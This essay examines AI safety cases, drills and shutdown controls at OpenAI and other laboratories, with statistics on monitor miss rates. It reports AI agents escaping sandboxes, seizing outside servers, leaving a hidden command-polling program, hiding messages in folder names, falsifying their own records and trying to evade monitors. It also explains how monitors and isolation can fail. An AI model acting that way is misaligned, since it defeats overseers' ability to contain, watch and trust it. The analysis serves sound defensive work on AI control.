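Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he cited Meta's decision to delay a model. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic support his view that a company can hold back without an agreement. They don't show that every company would do so, or that any company would wait long enough if a problem took many months to solve.

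The US government opposes a general slowdown. The Associated Press reported that President Donald Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. That day he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on the companies to regulate themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Altman says that discussing perplexity could advance the accord's aim of common safety standards, but the accord does not oblige anyone to stop at a particular level.

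When governments are reluctant to act, companies find it harder to set a joint limit, even if they want one. Competitors that agree to restrict their development may risk breaking antitrust law, and an agreement without legal force would not stop companies outside it. Developers of open-weight models and companies in other countries would gain the most by staying out.

The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections may change American policy. Some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate work on AI, but Trump remains president and can veto a bill that imposes broad restrictions. For now, each company decides for itself when to stop and when it has done enough to resume.

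## How can a control be shown adequate before it is needed?

A company that decides for itself when to resume work has to judge whether its controls will hold. If it waits for an accident, it finds out too late. A month without incidents proves little, because the agents may not have tried to escape.

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe, before the work begins. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

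### A safety case for one test

Take the cyber evaluations that OpenAI resumed on 7 July 2026, and the claim that they cannot affect outside systems. Nobody can prove that absolutely, so a usable case says how small the remaining chance must be, perhaps 1% for the whole series of tests. The claim then breaks into three parts:

- Isolation: the agents have no route to an outside system, either directly or through a service they can reach.
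- Detection: if an agent finds a route anyway, an alarm quickly reaches a person.
- Shutdown: that person can stop every affected run, and will do so before anyone is harmed.

Suppose isolation fails in one series of tests out of 20, the monitors miss one escape in ten, and staff act too late on one alarm in ten. Staff then stop 81% of escapes in time (0.9 × 0.9), and the chance of harm in a series is 0.05 × 0.19, or just under 1%. If isolation fails half the time, the chance rises to 9.5%, so good monitoring can't make up for weak isolation. Both figures assume that the three parts don't share a weakness, but layered defences often do.

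Detection and shutdown also have to be faster than the agents. OpenAI's August targets, set out in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), allow a total of one hour for both. In July the agents took 88 hours to get from their first internet access to running commands on Hugging Face's servers, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough. The same response might have been too slow in Anthropic's tests, where 15 outside systems ran Claude's malicious package in about an hour.

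The table applies the three parts to what people at OpenAI had seen by 7 July.

| Part of the claim | Evidence it needs | What staff had seen by 7 July | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A map of every route out, and failed escape attempts by models at least as capable as those in the test | Agents reached the internet in May and took over Artifactory in June; OpenAI had since repaired the flaw they used | Fails |
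| Detection | Records showing that monitors cover these runs, and results from planted incidents | Nobody recognised the takeover of 26 June until 5 July, after the service had broken down | Fails |
| Shutdown | A named person with authority to stop the runs, and timed stops of real runs | On 27 June staff advised that a run whose agents had broken their limits need not stop | Fails |

Isolation fails even though nobody yet knew about the flaw the agents would use next. OpenAI's repairs had closed a known route but gave no evidence about others, and Artifactory still linked the agents to the outside. OpenAI could have got that evidence by letting the same models attack the rebuilt service for a day or two, with a dummy server in place of the internet. In the real tests the agents needed at most about 24 hours to get out, so a trial of that length would probably have exposed the problem.

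A case based only on what the leaders of the July response knew would have looked better, because they had not heard about the May sighting or the June findings. It would still have failed on detection, since they knew that agents had taken over a server and that responders had found it because of the breakdown, not the takeover. To learn about the May sighting and the June findings, whoever wrote the case would have had to ask other teams whether agents had ever exceeded their limits, and get an answer.

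### What OpenAI proposed

On 28 September OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Several provisions address what went wrong in July. Somebody from another team would write a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team would have to answer it. OpenAI would need a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermined a case, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. If that rule had applied on 5 July, the takeover of Artifactory should have suspended every run that relied on it until somebody had written a new argument for isolation. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI would also keep agents'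 transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, a sensible precaution after agents falsified parts of their own records.

OpenAI restarted frontier training three days later, and by 18 November it said it had introduced safety cases. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved case, Raj reported when OpenAI announced Control Room, its system for stopping jobs. Six weeks earlier, the company had called full safety cases an aspiration, so many of the approved cases are presumably much simpler than an aviation engineer would expect.

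Outsiders play only a small part in this process. Senior managers approve a safety case, and the board's safety committee and auditors can examine it. The public is promised the findings of investigations into serious incidents, but these arrive after the safety case has failed. OpenAI named four outside assessors in November, but none of them has the job of approving safety cases. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body by early 2027, and it may produce a common standard. However, these three companies' safety cases are the ones that most need checking.

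### Testing by drill

A laboratory can test detection and shutdown without waiting for a real escape. Staff can test a monitor by mixing the record of a dangerous run in with ordinary ones and checking whether the monitor flags it. They can test the people on call by sending an unannounced alarm and recording when somebody acknowledges it, decides what to do and acts. They can also practise a shutdown on a harmless run.

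The escape of 20 September shows why each step needs to be timed separately. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and staff had to shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later. A practice shutdown of that kind of run would probably have revealed beforehand that the automatic stop was broken.

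OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the company's system for stopping jobs keeps working even when other systems fail. Staff could check that claim, and the 35-second limit for stopping a job, by stopping jobs when traffic is heaviest or when part of the network is switched off. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not disclosed any independent results under different operating conditions, how often it has used the system, or how many false alerts have stopped work.

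Such a drill would also have to check more than the model's output. A research program can keep running after Control Room has cut it off from the model, CIOL explains. During the Hugging Face attack, agents left a program on the company's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Cutting off the model would have stopped the agents from writing more commands, but somebody would still have had to find and remove the program. Control Room also can't stop a job that never registered with it, and OpenAI constantly searches for models running outside the system, The Insider reports.

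OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, included "safety drills" to test how the company's culture would hold up in an emergency. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* noted this with approval.

In October 2026 OpenAI described a related way of testing its monitors, using recorded and simulated incidents. Some of these involved advanced agents trying to evade or disable the monitors, according to Business Standard. Recorded incidents are realistic, but catching one again proves little if engineers designed the monitor after studying it. Simulated incidents can include events that have never happened, but only ones that somebody has imagined. Tests with agents that attack the monitor are the most useful of these for finding new weaknesses, because the agents may try something nobody imagined.

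### What a clean record proves

Suppose a monitor misses a fraction p of dangerous runs. The chance that it catches all of n independent planted incidents is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

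| Drills without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Time needed at one drill a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 day |
| 30 | About 10% | 1 month |
| 300 | About 1% | 10 months |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 8 years |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | 82 years |

(The top row uses the exact formula, because the approximation doesn't work for so few drills.)

OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have caught the July intrusion covers only one incident. Even if the claim is correct, and even if nobody had used that incident to improve the monitor, one success can't rule out a miss rate of 90%.

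One miss in n drills raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a laboratory would need about 470 drills instead of 300 to support a miss rate below 1%. If it repairs the monitor after a miss, it can't drop the failed drill and keep the other 299. Those drills tested the monitor before the repair, so the count has to start again.

Software can replay thousands of incidents to test a monitor, so a monitor could reach the bottom row of the table. A laboratory can't test the people on call that many times, so it will never have good evidence that they respond correctly 9,999 times in 10,000. If a safety case needs that level of reliability, it has to rely on an automatic control.

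The drills also have to be independent. Suppose a laboratory runs 300 drills by making 30 slightly different versions of each of ten incidents, and the monitor either catches all the versions of an incident or misses them all. The laboratory then has ten trials instead of 300, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

### What ordinary tests miss

The calculation assumes that every drill is scored correctly. Laboratories increasingly leave the scoring to another model, and Anthropic's paper of 13 November gives reasons for caution, Business Standard reports. An automated judge may pass an answer with harmful information because the answer also includes a warning. It may also prefer longer answers, or answers from models made by the same company. If a judge overlooks half of all misses, 300 drills with no recorded miss support a miss rate below about 2%, not 1%.

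Most of the paper concerns tests that examine one reply at a time. In its example, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. No single question looks harmful, but the whole conversation suggests a romance scam. The same difficulty arises with agents. OpenAI's agents built their July message board out of folder names, and creating a folder is ordinary. A planted incident of one obviously bad act would not test whether a monitor can recognise a pattern like that.

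Anthropic also warns that a model can pass a test without having the quality the test is meant to measure. The questions may be predictable, the answers may be accessible in the test environment, or the model may have seen both in training. Anthropic recommends new and varied material. For drills, this means retiring an incident once engineers have used it to improve the monitor.

The paper distinguishes tests that observe a behaviour from tests that show whether a particular change affected it. A safety case needs the second kind to support any claim that a control prevents harm. To measure a control's effect, staff would run the same simulated incidents with the control on and off, changing nothing else. OpenAI measured its hundredfold reduction in attacks with two things changed at once, so that result would not meet this standard.

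### When the model changes

A clean record in drills is evidence only about the models that took part. A new model may do dangerous things that the old one never did. Suppose a monitor misses at most 1% of the familiar kinds of incident, but 10% of the new model's dangerous runs are of an unfamiliar kind, and the monitor misses half of those. Its overall miss rate is then between 5% and 6%, even after 300 clean drills. OpenAI saw unfamiliar failures in July, when a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. A more capable model may also detect that an incident is planted and behave better than it otherwise would.

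Running drills slowly makes the problem worse, because 300 drills at one a day take ten months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 5.7-fold in that time, and the finished record describes models that the laboratory no longer uses.

The inference is weakest for isolation. A monitor that misses one incident in 100 does so partly by chance, but a sandbox with a hidden flaw may stop every attempt by a model that can't find the flaw and none by a model that can. AISI's Zero Energy network showed this pattern, stopping GPT-5.6 Sol every time but GPT-6 Astra in none of its completed runs. If the network had been a sandbox, Sol's failed attempts, however many, would have been no evidence that it could contain Astra.

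One remedy is to repeat the test with the new model before giving it more access. OpenAI's guidelines recommend attacking the sandbox with copies of the model saved during training, according to The Indian Express. The attacker is then nearly as capable as the model the sandbox has to contain. The model keeps improving after each copy is saved, but a laboratory can narrow that gap by testing more often.

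The other remedy is to rely on facts that don't depend on the model's skill. A computer with no internet connection is still disconnected when a much stronger model runs on it, whereas a filter that no model has bypassed has been shown to work only against the models that tried. OpenAI's decision to train frontier models without live internet access is a step in this direction, but the isolation is not entirely physical. It still depends partly on virtual machines and network settings, which a strong model might defeat.

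### Objections from older industries

A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in concluding that its system is safe. British offshore oil and gas companies also write their own safety cases. The practice followed Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which 167 people died after explosions on a North Sea platform. The operator writes the case because it knows the platform best, but it is not allowed to run the platform until a government regulator has accepted the case.

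Nobody outside OpenAI has that power over a training run. The company's dissent reports partly make up for this, since the people who write them are supposed to find faults, but they work for OpenAI too. The capability thresholds that Altman and Brockman have since proposed don't change this, because OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what governments would do. So far the company has described a role for itself like the operator's in the offshore system, but no role like the regulator's.

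thezvi worries about "the enumeration pattern", meaning that a company lists the risks it knows about, answers each one and takes the list to be complete. He doubts that carrying out everything in OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A case can reduce the problem by making claims about outcomes, such as that no route out exists, instead of claiming that staff have closed the routes on a list. It can't remove the problem, because staff still have to decide where to look for routes.

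He also wants an attempt to count as an incident even when a control stops it. Under his rule, the three failed attempts to get online through the rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July would have counted as an incident and cast doubt on the case for isolation the day before the tests resumed. Failed attempts also show staff where agents are looking, which no list made in advance can do.

Paperwork can also take the place of scrutiny, as it did with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. In September 2006 one of these aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that it had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the work as form-filling. An independent adviser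 was involved but did not check the work properly, which suggests that outside review may not be enough.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have them written in-house in language people could understand, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. AI laboratories have less excuse for that assumption than the Nimrod's engineers, who could point to 30 years of flying.

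David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn, argues that critics must "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. His view carries some weight because he led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that people determined to get around a rule will manage it.

OpenAI now requires an approved case for research jobs with agents. This is better than a report that nobody has to read, but it also gives researchers a reason to copy an old case that passed. OpenAI could show that its reviewers scrutinize cases by publishing how many they have sent back, and why.
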